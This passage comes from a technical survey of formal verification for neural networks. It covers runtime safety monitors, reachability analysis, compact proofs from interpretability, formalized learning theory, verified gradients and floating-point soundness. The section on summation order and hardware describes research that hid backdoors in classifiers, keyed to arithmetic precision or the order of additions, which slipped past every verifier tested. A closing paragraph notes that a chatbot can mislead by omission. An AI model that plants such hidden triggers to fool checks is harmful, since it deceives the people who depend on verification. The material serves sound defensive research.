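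The simulator also departed from the written specification. By default, its "brake" action only lowered the car's target speed, so a car traveling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting before their proof could apply to the simulated car.

The derived condition is useful even for a network that fails it. A monitor can check every action while the car is driving and brake whenever the network's choice violates the condition. With the car in front braking hard, the first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs on its own and in none with the monitor. The monitored controller satisfies the condition whatever the network's weights are, so nobody has to verify the network. But the monitor's code must be correct, and the tests used an unverified Python version.

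KeYmaera X can prove properties of a differential equation without solving it, which is an advantage over a general-purpose proof assistant. The dosing proof depends on an explicit formula for the concentration, and many physical systems have no such formula. However, Daggitt and colleagues note that Teuber and colleagues join the network result to the KeYmaera X proof with a theorem proved on paper, whereas Vehicle's users join the two inside the proof assistant. In both approaches, the network result comes from an unverified program. NCubeV's experiments used nnenum, one of the verifiers that gave incorrect results in VNN-COMP 2026.

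### Reachability over a limited time

Reachability tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV analyze the network and the physical system together. They start with a set of possible states, compute a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, and repeat. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. The sets are overestimates, and the errors accumulate. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the analyses rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps.

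The crosswind example is especially unsuitable for this method. The wind speed can change by 1 at every step, so after 100 steps it may lie anywhere between −100 and 100, and the car's sideways velocity has to cancel it. A tool that bounds wind and velocity separately must allow for both pointing the same way, which would put the car far off the road. Better tools track how the two are related, but the set of reachable states still grows with every step. The tool could conclude that the system is safe forever if the set fitted inside an earlier one, but it never does. The invariant avoids the problem because it bounds p + v + w and leaves v and w unbounded.

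The great advantage of reachability tools is that they are automatic, so nobody has to find ψ, an envelope or an invariant. They can also establish safety for a network that violates ψ, as long as the violations occur only in states the system cannot reach from the given start. A time-limited guarantee is enough for a maneuver that ends after a few seconds, such as parking.

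## Average accuracy, generalisation and training

A controller is safe only if it behaves well in every state it can reach, but a spam filter or an image classifier is usually judged by its average accuracy, sometimes over inputs that nobody has collected yet. Theorems can also concern the training procedure, for example that it computes gradients correctly. Proof assistants can handle all of these properties, but many of the theorems assume something about the data that no kernel can check.

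### Accuracy over a finite set of inputs

If the set of possible inputs is finite and known, average accuracy can be calculated by counting correct answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and one attention head, and only the random seeds differ. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The networks answer 99.92% of them correctly on average, with about 13,400 errors per network.

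The theorem to prove is that a given network's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof combines a program that computes b from the network's weights with a general argument that, for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. As with the program that tests for primes, the same argument covers every network, so only the program has to run again for a new one. Gross and colleagues created 102 such strategies and tried them on all 151 networks. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

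The longest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A shorter proof must use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues obtained this knowledge through mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a network's algorithm from its weights. Their networks give each number in the input a share of attention and add up the numbers' contributions, weighted by these shares. The attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 when a number increases by one, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies it to the output.

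The cubic proof, which is far shorter, exploits the fact that the contributions add up. Take the input (20, 60, 5, 9) and ignore the slight effect of the order. The network prefers 60 to a particular wrong answer if

s(20) + s(60) + s(5) + s(9) > 0,

where each term depends only on the number in brackets, the wrong answer and the last number in the input, here 9. This sum is exactly halfway between the sums for (20, 60, 20, 9) and (5, 60, 5, 9). If the network gets both of those inputs right, both sums are positive for every wrong answer, and so is the sum for the original input. The program therefore only has to test inputs in which all numbers other than the largest and the last are equal, and it allows for the order by assuming the worst case. The work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the inputs are.

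Sub-cubic proofs are even shorter because they bound parts of the network separately instead of going through all these combinations. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. The table gives averages over 151 networks for each task.

| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Guaranteed accuracy, 4 numbers | Operations, 20 numbers | Guaranteed accuracy, 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
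| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | infeasible |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

For 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

The shortest proofs lose accuracy largely because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In the matrix that determines attention, one simple pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next. The remainder looks random and has almost no effect on the answers, but a proof must still account for it. Computing it exactly would mean multiplying four matrices, which takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. They would have to bound the noise in each matrix separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude too large, which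 makes the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful.

No kernel checked any of this work. Gross explains in Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that his team wrote the programs in PyTorch and the general arguments on paper, although a proof assistant could handle both. The arguments are also about exact real numbers, while the programs use rounded ones, and Gross and colleagues leave that gap to future work. The cubic proof takes about 34 million operations, which may be few enough for a kernel to evaluate, but the exhaustive proof is too long.

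A guarantee about average accuracy does not show where the errors are. A network with 95.3% accuracy could fail on three quarters of the inputs that contain the number 63. However, the programs bound the accuracy on separate groups of inputs before combining the results, so one can give some groups more weight without a new argument. These theorems also need no assumption about data, because the inputs and their weights are part of the statement.

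### From hand-written to automatic explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements form 14,400 input pairs. Their program ran three times faster than an exhaustive test and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier papers' explanations of this kind of network yielded no useful guarantee. The program takes a proposed explanation as an untrusted input and must return a valid bound on accuracy even if the explanation is wrong, so the explanation works like a certificate.

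Gross and colleagues' transformers contain no ReLUs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a network that adds numbers modulo 59 and has a layer of 512 ReLUs. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The error depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so they could compute a bound on it in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the layer on every input. They count a bound as informative if the error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a weak requirement.

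In all these cases, people had to work out a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of the first by one list of features. The proof tracks how far the real activity can be from the crosscoder's reconstruction. If layer l stretches distances by a factor of at most K_l, and the reconstruction adds a new error e_l, the total error ε_l satisfies

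ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + e_l.

An early error that doubles in every layer grows about a thousandfold in ten layers. The method gives informative bounds for single layers, but the errors of current crosscoders are too large for it to give an informative bound on a whole language model, even a small one.

### A bound for unseen inputs

Nobody can list all the photographs or emails that a classifier might receive. Statistical learning theory instead assumes that examples are independent draws from some unknown distribution D. Let L(h) be the probability that a classifier h gets a new example from D wrong, and let L̂(h) be its share of errors on a sample of n examples. A generalization bound limits the difference between the two. One of the simplest combines Hoeffding's inequality with a finite set of classifiers:

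For every distribution D, every finite set H of classifiers, every n and every ε > 0, if the sample consists of n independent draws from D, then with probability at least 1 − 2|H|e^(−2nε²),

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H.

For a single classifier chosen in advance, the difference exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens for at least one member of H is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which gives the factor |H|. The bound has to cover all of H because training uses the sample to choose a classifier.

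For a probability of 99%, the margin is ε = √(ln(200|H|)/(2n)). With n = 10,000, if the sample is a test set and the network was fixed beforehand, |H| is 1 and the margin is 1.6 percentage points. If developers use the test set to choose among 1,000 finished networks, the margin rises only to 2.5 points. If the sample is instead the training set and H contains every network with 1,000 8-bit weights, |H| is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ and the margin is 53 points, which is useless. A million training examples would reduce it to 5.3 points. A network with a million such weights would need about 1.1 billion examples for a margin of 5 points.

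Unlike the standard properties of fixed networks, the theorem is a higher-order statement, because it quantifies over sets of functions and over distributions, which are functions that assign probabilities to sets. Both quantifiers are at the front of the goal, where they cause no difficulty. Most of the work in formalizing such results is in the underlying probability theory.

### Formalized learning theory

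Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart's system MLCert (2019) formalized generalization bounds for neural networks in Rocq. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues point out in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) that MLCert restricts a network's parameters to a finite set. The restriction is realistic because computers store weights in a finite number of bits, but a bound that counts every possible setting of the weights quickly becomes as weak as the bound for 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ networks.

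A decision stump labels a number 1 if it is at or below some threshold and 0 if it is above. There are infinitely many stumps, one for each threshold. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) uses Lean to prove that stumps are nonetheless "probably approximately correct" learnable. This means that for every positive ε and δ, there is a sample size n at which training achieves an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) describes the training rule, which uses the largest example labelled 1 as the threshold.

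The resulting stump is wrong only on numbers between its own threshold and the true one. For its error rate to exceed 5%, all n examples must have missed a region just below the true threshold that has a probability of at least 5%. The chance of this is at most 0.95ⁿ, which is below 1% for n = 90. Ninety examples are enough for every distribution and every true threshold. In a formal statement, n has to be chosen before the distribution, since the person collecting the data doesn't know the distribution.

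The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently and that some threshold labels them all correctly. The second assumption matters in practice because, with this training rule, one mislabelled large number can ruin the result.

Sonoda and colleagues' theorem covers much more general families of functions. In place of |H| it uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family F can match random signs. For examples x₁, …, xₙ, it is the average, over all 2ⁿ ways to choose signs σₖ = ±1, of

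sup over f in F of | (1/n) Σₖ σₖ f(xₖ) |.

If F contains a function for every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1, the maximum for functions with values between −1 and 1. If F contains only one function, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the complexity is close to 0 for large n. Let R be the average complexity over samples, and let the gap be the largest difference, over all f in F, between f's average on the sample and its expected value. If no function in F exceeds b in absolute value, then

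P( gap ≥ 2R + ε ) ≤ e^(−nε²/(2b²)).

For b = 1 and n = 10,000, the gap is below 2R + 0.03 with a probability of about 99%.

In Lean, the family is a single function that takes an index, such as a vector of weights, and returns a function on the data. The theorem holds for every such family and distribution that meet its conditions, some of which textbooks rarely state. The probability in the formula is defined only if the gap is a measurable function of the sample, and for an uncountable family it may not be. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable families. They then extend it to families in which a countable set of indices comes arbitrarily close to all the others and f(x) depends continuously on the index. Networks with real-valued weights usually qualify, since rational numbers can approximate the weights.

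*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalized sharper bounds. Its main idea, localization, is to measure the complexity of only the functions close to the best one, because training is unlikely to end up far from it. The project has about 30,000 lines of Lean and took about 500 hours of supervised work. People designed the proof strategies and split the theorems into lemmas, and Claude Code wrote the formal proofs without adding axioms or leaving gaps. Like Sonoda and colleagues' project, it applies its general theorems to linear models, which are much simpler than the networks in use today.

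### Independence in the theorem and in the data

Sonoda and colleagues' theorem assumes that the samples are independent, but does not list this among its hypotheses. The assumption is part of the conclusion, because the theorem computes the probability under μⁿ, the distribution of n independent draws from μ.

A kernel can check this theorem and count a network's errors on a file of examples, but it cannot check that the examples were drawn independently from D. That depends on how people collected them, and careful selection could have produced the same file.

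Suppose a hospital tests a network on 10,000 scans, 100 from each of 100 patients. If the results are independent, Hoeffding's inequality with n = 10,000 gives a margin of 1.6 points. But if the network is always right or always wrong on all the scans of one patient, the test has only 100 independent results, and the margin is 16 points. The formal theorem is true in both cases. Its guarantee doesn't cover scans from a hospital with different patients or equipment, because it requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the sample.

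A kernel can certify that the method gives a correct margin at least 99% of the time if the draws are independent. This does not prove a bound on this particular network's error rate, because the 99% is a probability over the drawing of the sample. Once the sample is fixed, the difference between L(h) and L̂(h) is either within the margin or not, and the theorem does not establish which.

*Sightline* (2026), a paper on data flow in applications built on language models, includes 2,266 lines of Lean for its theoretical results. It weakens the statistical premise by assuming only that clusters of data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Examples within a cluster may depend on each other, so each patient in the hospital could be a cluster. Independent clusters from one distribution satisfy the assumption, but replacing the hospital's scanner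 halfway through the study might violate it.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes certificates for a number computed from the trained network and its training data. A low value counts as evidence of good generalization. The certificate confirms only that the number is correct. Whether low values go with good performance on new data is an empirical question.

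### Verified gradients

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The adjustments follow the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. An incorrect derivative formula can go unnoticed for a long time because the network may still learn, only less well. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a machine-learning system in Lean for models that involve random sampling. They proved that its gradient estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true gradient on average. The proof treats the numbers as exact reals.

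George and colleagues prove a general theorem about backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients. Backpropagation goes through a calculation from the end to the beginning and applies the chain rule at each step. If a value feeds into several later steps, it adds up their contributions. For the loss w · w, for instance, each of the two factors contributes w, so the derivative is 2w. The theorem states that for a computation graph G with the function f, an input x and a vector v,

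backprop(G, x, v) = Df(x)ᵀ v,

where Df(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. If f has a single output and v = 1, the right side is the gradient. Like the proof for interval propagation, this one combines a separate fact about each kind of operation.

The main hypothesis, called `GraphFDerivCorrect`, is that every operation in the graph has a correct derivative rule. ReLU does not satisfy this at 0, where its graph has a corner and no derivative exists. Take the function

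f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals x and therefore has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets ReLU's slope at 0 to 0, so backpropagation at x = 0 returns 0 instead of 1. For such cases George and colleagues have a version of the hypothesis that concerns a single input and comes with explicit side conditions. For a ReLU, the natural condition is that its own input is not 0.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. When training runs on a graphics processor, Lean calls native code that the kernel does not check. Where George and colleagues have only tested that this code agrees with the formal definitions, they record the agreement as an assumption. A correct gradient does not guarantee that training will succeed or that the loss measures what the developers care about.

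### Convergence in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If there are finitely many states and actions and all the probabilities are known, value iteration finds the best strategy. It keeps a table V with an estimated value for each state and repeatedly replaces it with a new table TV, where

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

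Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Applying T to two tables multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Since T leaves the true optimal values V* unchanged, the estimates converge to V*. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 10, and starting from a table of zeros, 66 rounds bring every error below 0.01. Koundinya Vajjha and colleagues formalized convergence proofs for value iteration and a related method in Rocq in 2021, under the name CertRL.

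Q-learning does not require the probabilities as input, because it updates its table after every action the agent takes. In 2025, Shangtong Zhang formalized a proof in Lean that Q-learning converges with probability 1. The usual theorem assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the step sizes α₁, α₂, … of the updates have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite one. A kernel can confirm the condition on step sizes for a formula such as αₜ = 1/t, but a constant step size, which is common in practice, violates it. Training runs are finite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the table when training stops. If a neural network replaces the table, the theorem no longer applies, and Q-learning can diverge.

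For a small problem with known probabilities, checking the finished table is easier than proving anything about its training. If TV and V differ by at most η in every state, then V differs from V* by at most η/(1 − γ), because the distance from V to V* is at most η plus the distance from TV to V*, and the latter is at most γ times the distance from V to V*. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, every value is within 0.01 of the optimum. A kernel can verify this by computing one round of value iteration, even if the training run that produced V met none of the convergence theorem's assumptions. The bound applies to the environment in which the agent will act only if the probabilities in P describe that environment.

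## Exact real numbers and the arithmetic of deployed networks

Most of the theorems so far treat a network's weights, inputs and outputs as exact real numbers. The programs that run networks round after nearly every operation, so a theorem that is true of the mathematical function can be false of the program. Their outputs usually differ only slightly, but the difference can change a network's decision, and whoever chooses the weights can make it large.

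### One sum in 32-bit arithmetic

Most networks run in 32-bit floating point, or float32. A float32 number uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The leading binary digit is normally 1 and isn't stored, so the number has 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 fits exactly, but just above that, neighboring float32 numbers are 2 apart. Under the IEEE 754 standard, the computer by default rounds the exact result of each basic operation to the nearest float32 number. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

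Now consider the sum

16777216 + 1 − 16777216.

The exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1. In float32, evaluated from left to right, the addition gives 16,777,217, which lies halfway between the neighbouring float32 numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The computer rounds it to 16,777,216, and the subtraction leaves 0. With 64-bit numbers, or with the subtraction first, the answer is 1.

A single neuron computes this sum if its weights are 16777216 and 1, its two inputs are both 1 and its bias is −16777216. Suppose a car brakes when the neuron's output is above 0.5. A kernel can correctly prove that, in exact real arithmetic, the output is 1 and the car brakes. But the program computes 0, so the car does not brake.

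### Counterexamples to verified networks

Ordinary trained networks have much smaller rounding errors, but these can still change the classification of an input near a decision boundary. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained small networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and photographs (CIFAR-10) and checked their robustness with the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, so that some permitted change almost altered the classification. Then they added random changes of about 10⁻⁷ per pixel, looking for a case where rounding error altered it. They tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing the same convolution in PyTorch, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast GPU method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32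 of these.

Darkened images are somewhat artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar counterexamples for unaltered test images. MIPVerify also calculates in floating point, so some of Jia and Rinard's counterexamples may be due to errors in the verifier.

The follow-up paper, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), rules out errors in the verifier by targeting a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof. The certifier computes a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin m(x), the winning class's score minus another class's score, by at most L · d. It certifies x for the radius ε if m(x) > L · ε for every other class. This method usually underestimates robustness, which might leave enough room for rounding errors.

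Murray nevertheless found 30 counterexamples for each of three networks, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the radii normally used for these networks, around 0.1 to 0.3, a search found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

The results changed when Murray altered the weights. The modified digit network adds one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancels the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change makes almost no difference, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In float32, the change makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the certified images now had counterexamples at the normal radius. For the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, 370 of the certified images (7.9%) had them.

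### Summation order and hardware

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) describes an order as a sequence of steps, each replacing two numbers with their rounded sum. For ten numbers there are about 2.6 billion such sequences, although many give the same result. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the software library, the hardware and how many inputs the network processes at once.

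Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above and change the network's predictions when the result matches a particular precision or order of addition. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, whose backdoor depended on the order of addition, was run in PyTorch on a GPU. It was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

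Szász and colleagues then gave such networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the precision backdoor. The hardest order-based backdoor adds 512 ones and a very large number, then subtracts the large number. The result is 512 if the ones are added first, but 0 if the large number comes first, because each 1 is then lost to rounding. All ten configurations missed this backdoor too, although none of the eight tested environments triggered it.

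Some of these verifiers round their bounds outward, so that the bounds always contain the exact real value. The bounds also contain the float32 result if the verifier uses the same precision and order of additions as the deployed program. Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds can miss the result when the program adds in a different order. Finding the order that gives the most extreme result is probably hard in general, and simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it.

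### Adding an error margin

One remedy is to prove how far rounding can move the output and require the real-number result to hold with at least that much room. Barring overflow and results extremely close to zero, a rounded operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u and u = 2⁻²⁴ for float32. From this, *TAO* (2025) derives the standard bound for a sum s of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ and its computed value ŝ:

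|ŝ − s| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) · Σ|xᵢ|.

For 784 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.0005. For 16777216 + 1 − 16777216, the bound is about 4. The exact answer, 1, is only 0.5 above the threshold of 0.5, so the bound correctly rules out concluding that the car will brake. As Murray notes, this kind of bound holds for every order of additions, so we don't need to know which order the hardware uses.

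TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* describes the last step as a transfer lemma. If the rounded output is within ε of the exact output, and the exact output exceeds a threshold by more than ε, then the rounded output also exceeds the threshold. In the crosswind example, if rounding changes the controller's output by at most 0.001, proving the network's requirement over the real numbers with a limit of 1.249 instead of 1.25 is enough. Lean has checked such error bounds for linear layers and small networks, as well as a theorem that widens the real-number interval for a two-layer ReLU network to contain the rounded output. TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* reports that by November 2026 a tactic called `roundoff` could prove rounding bounds directly from an operation's Lean code, and that the library included a bound for a transformer block.

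Murray applies the same idea to robustness. Write m̂ for the margin that the float32 program computes, E₁ for a bound on its rounding error at x, and E₂ for a bound that holds at every input x′ within ε of x. Then

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − L · ε − E₂ ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − L · ε − E₂.

If the last expression is positive, rounding cannot change the classification. The middle step has to use the exact margin, because the rounded margin can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. Murray computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the existing error by a bounded factor and adds new rounding error. A separate check rules out overflow.

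Murray's certifier rejected every known false certificate. On the unmodified digit network, the share of test images it certified fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, because the inputs are much larger relative to the radius and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Measuring the actual error against a 64-bit run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33%. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

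Rocq has checked all the numbered results in this work, given some standard facts about matrix norms that Murray states as axioms. The formal proof covers only one order of additions, and the claim that the bound holds for every order comes from a textbook. The certifier is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines.

### Float32 inside a proof assistant

A proof about rounding needs a definition of floating-point arithmetic in the proof assistant's logic. Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond's Flocq provides one for Rocq, and FloatSpec is a version for Lean. *IEEE Floating Point* provides one for Isabelle. Lean's built-in `Float32` type can't serve this purpose because the kernel cannot calculate with it. According to the type's documentation, as reproduced by the search engine LeanSearch, its addition compiles to C's addition operator.

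TorchLean therefore defines an executable version, `IEEE32Exec`, which represents each number by its 32 bits and specifies every rounding step, along with infinities and invalid results such as 0/0. The kernel can in principle use this definition to evaluate 16777216 + 1 − 16777216 and confirm that the result is 0. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* describes theorems that connect the definition to the simpler model used for error bounds. They state that the basic operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, if the result is finite. The IEEE standard does not fix the results of functions such as tanh in the same way, so a program that uses them also depends on the accuracy of a mathematical library.

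Defining the arithmetic down to every bit makes calculations slow. In one experiment by George and colleagues, part of a search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with `IEEE32Exec`.

Once the arithmetic is fully defined, a property of a fixed network covers only finitely many inputs, so an algorithm can always decide it by trying them all. This is true even of networks with sigmoids, for which decidability over the real numbers is an open question. But when each input consists of more than a few 32-bit numbers, trying them all is infeasible. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) instead translates a network's finite-precision code into first-order formulas for automatic solvers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a related approach, which writes the network as a C program and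 uses software verifiers. Murray reports that these verifiers solve few problems in a benchmark whose largest networks have 170,000 parameters.

New hardware will need new definitions. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to model a forthcoming standard for low-precision machine-learning arithmetic. Some formats in the standard have only one bit of precision, and rounding may be random.

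### Quantized networks

A quantized network uses numbers with few bits, often integers, to save memory and energy. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines fixed-point formats in which a number with b bits, f of them after the binary point, is n/2ᶠ for an integer n from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. For example, the format with b = 8 and f = 4 represents the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375.

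Integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order unless a sum leaves the available range. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 128 · 128 = 16,384 in absolute value, so a 32-bit register can hold the sum of up to 131,071 such products without overflow. Within that limit, the result is the same on any hardware, and a kernel can reproduce it exactly. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) comes with a Lean development with kernel-checked results about sufficient register sizes. If a sum leaves the range, the order can matter, because some processors replace a result that is too large with the largest available number. In 8-bit arithmetic on such a processor, 100 + 100 − 100 becomes 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100.

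A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to its quantized version, because rounding the weights and intermediate results creates a different function. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) cites experiments in which the two versions gave very different verification results. Efficient methods for real-valued ReLU networks do not work well on quantized ones. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) describes the usual alternative, encoding the calculation bit by bit as a logical formula and giving it to a solver.

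Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get exact results from floating-point hardware. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, the exact output of a linear layer is a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's error is always below 1/512, rounding the computed output to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. This method still requires a proof of the error bound, but the bound can be a rough one that covers many implementations.

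### From the model file to the running program

Even if a proof models arithmetic correctly, it applies to the network as defined in the proof assistant, which may differ from the deployed one. George and colleagues point out that tools that export a network often record only the operations performed in one run, so if the program contains an "if", the exported file may include only the branch taken. The ONNX format also leaves out details such as the order of additions. TorchLean's *Why Verification Matters* lists further possible errors, including swapped rows and columns in a weight matrix and preprocessing steps that the verified network omits. For instance, when a program divides pixel values by 255 before passing them to the network, a theorem about pixel values from 0 to 1 applies only if that division is done correctly.

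TorchLean covers more of this path than most projects, and its documentation specifies which links it has proved:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Exact real numbers to rounded arithmetic | Proved for many operations, under conditions such as no overflow |
| Rounded arithmetic to the bit-level float32 definition | Proved for basic operations with finite results |
| Bit-level definition to the processor's or GPU's arithmetic | Assumed; tests compare results |
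| Single operations to whole GPU routines, such as matrix multiplication | Assumed; tests compare results |
| Python program to the network graph in Lean | Structure and types checked, agreement not proved |

A GPU's result depends on more than the correctness of each addition. Many GPUs have a fused operation that computes a · b + c and rounds only once. In float32, a separate multiplication rounds 4097 · 4097 = 16,785,409 to 16,785,408, so subtracting 16,785,408 leaves 0. The fused operation subtracts before rounding, so it returns 1. Both results follow the floating-point standard, and a compiler or library may use either method.

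TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* uses attention as an example of a partly proved link. Lean has checked that the definition of a fast, fused version of attention equals the ordinary definition. Only tests support the claim that the GPU code implements the fused version. The compiler, the driver, NVIDIA's libraries and the hardware remain in the trusted base.

Lean's list of axioms does not show most of this trust. According to TorchLean's *Trusted CUDA Runtime Boundary*, the GPU interface declares a single axiom, that the type of GPU memory buffers is not empty. The assumption that GPU arithmetic matches the formal definition is a hypothesis of the theorems that need it. A theorem about the network graph alone does not mention the GPU, so its reader has to find out separately how the deployed program computes its results.

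A small network can run on an ordinary processor with arithmetic defined in Lean, which avoids the GPU links. TorchLean offers this option for float32 and several other formats. The program still relies on Lean's compiler and the processor's integer arithmetic, but no longer on the processor's floating-point unit or NVIDIA's libraries.

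## Properties that lack a formal statement

A kernel can certify a property only after someone has written it as a formula. A limit on a network's output can be written in one line. Engineers have no exact formula for "the camera system recognizes pedestrians", so they prove a substitute. People do not even agree on what a formula for "the chatbot is honest" should express. In all three cases, a theorem can be true while the claim people care about is false.

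### Exact statements, proxies and missing statements

The first output of Aleksandrov and Völlinger's small network is max(0, 2.7x₁ + 1), which never exceeds 3.7 when x₁ is between 0 and 1. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of a pixel, and the programmer forgot to divide the camera's values by 255. A white pixel then enters the network as 255 instead of 1, and the device's output is 689.5, which is over the limit even though the theorem is true. Everyone can agree on what went wrong because the claim and its failure both concern numbers. The engineers can include the division in the formal model or reject inputs above 1.

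A formal statement that a network recognizes pedestrians would have to specify, for every array of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Developers train networks because they cannot write such a rule. They therefore prove a substitute property, usually that small changes to the pixels of a given photograph do not change the network's answer. Suppose a kernel has checked that changes of up to 0.02 per pixel never alter the answer "pedestrian" for a photograph of someone in a black coat in front of a white wall. If the person moves sideways by the width of one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by almost 1, nearly fifty times the permitted amount. The theorem does not cover the new image, and the network may miss the person.

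Proxies become less reliable when a system is optimized for them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, training a network only for robustness could produce one that gives every image the same answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe avoiding some proxies by specifying the whole system instead of the network. "The car never touches a person" is a statement about positions, so it doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels. But proving it still requires an assumption about when the camera system detects people, and test results may be the only support for that assumption.

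Honesty lacks even a standard proxy. Suppose an honest chatbot is defined as one that outputs only sentences from a database of true statements. A kernel could check a proof that a particular chatbot meets this definition, but the chatbot could still mislead users. If a user asks whether a bridge is safe, it might reply that the bridge passed its inspection in 2019 and omit that the bridge failed the next one. Dickson (2024) raises the same difficulty in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, with authentic photographs presented out of context. A stricter definition could require that an answer create no false beliefs, but then the proof would need a model of what the listener already believes.

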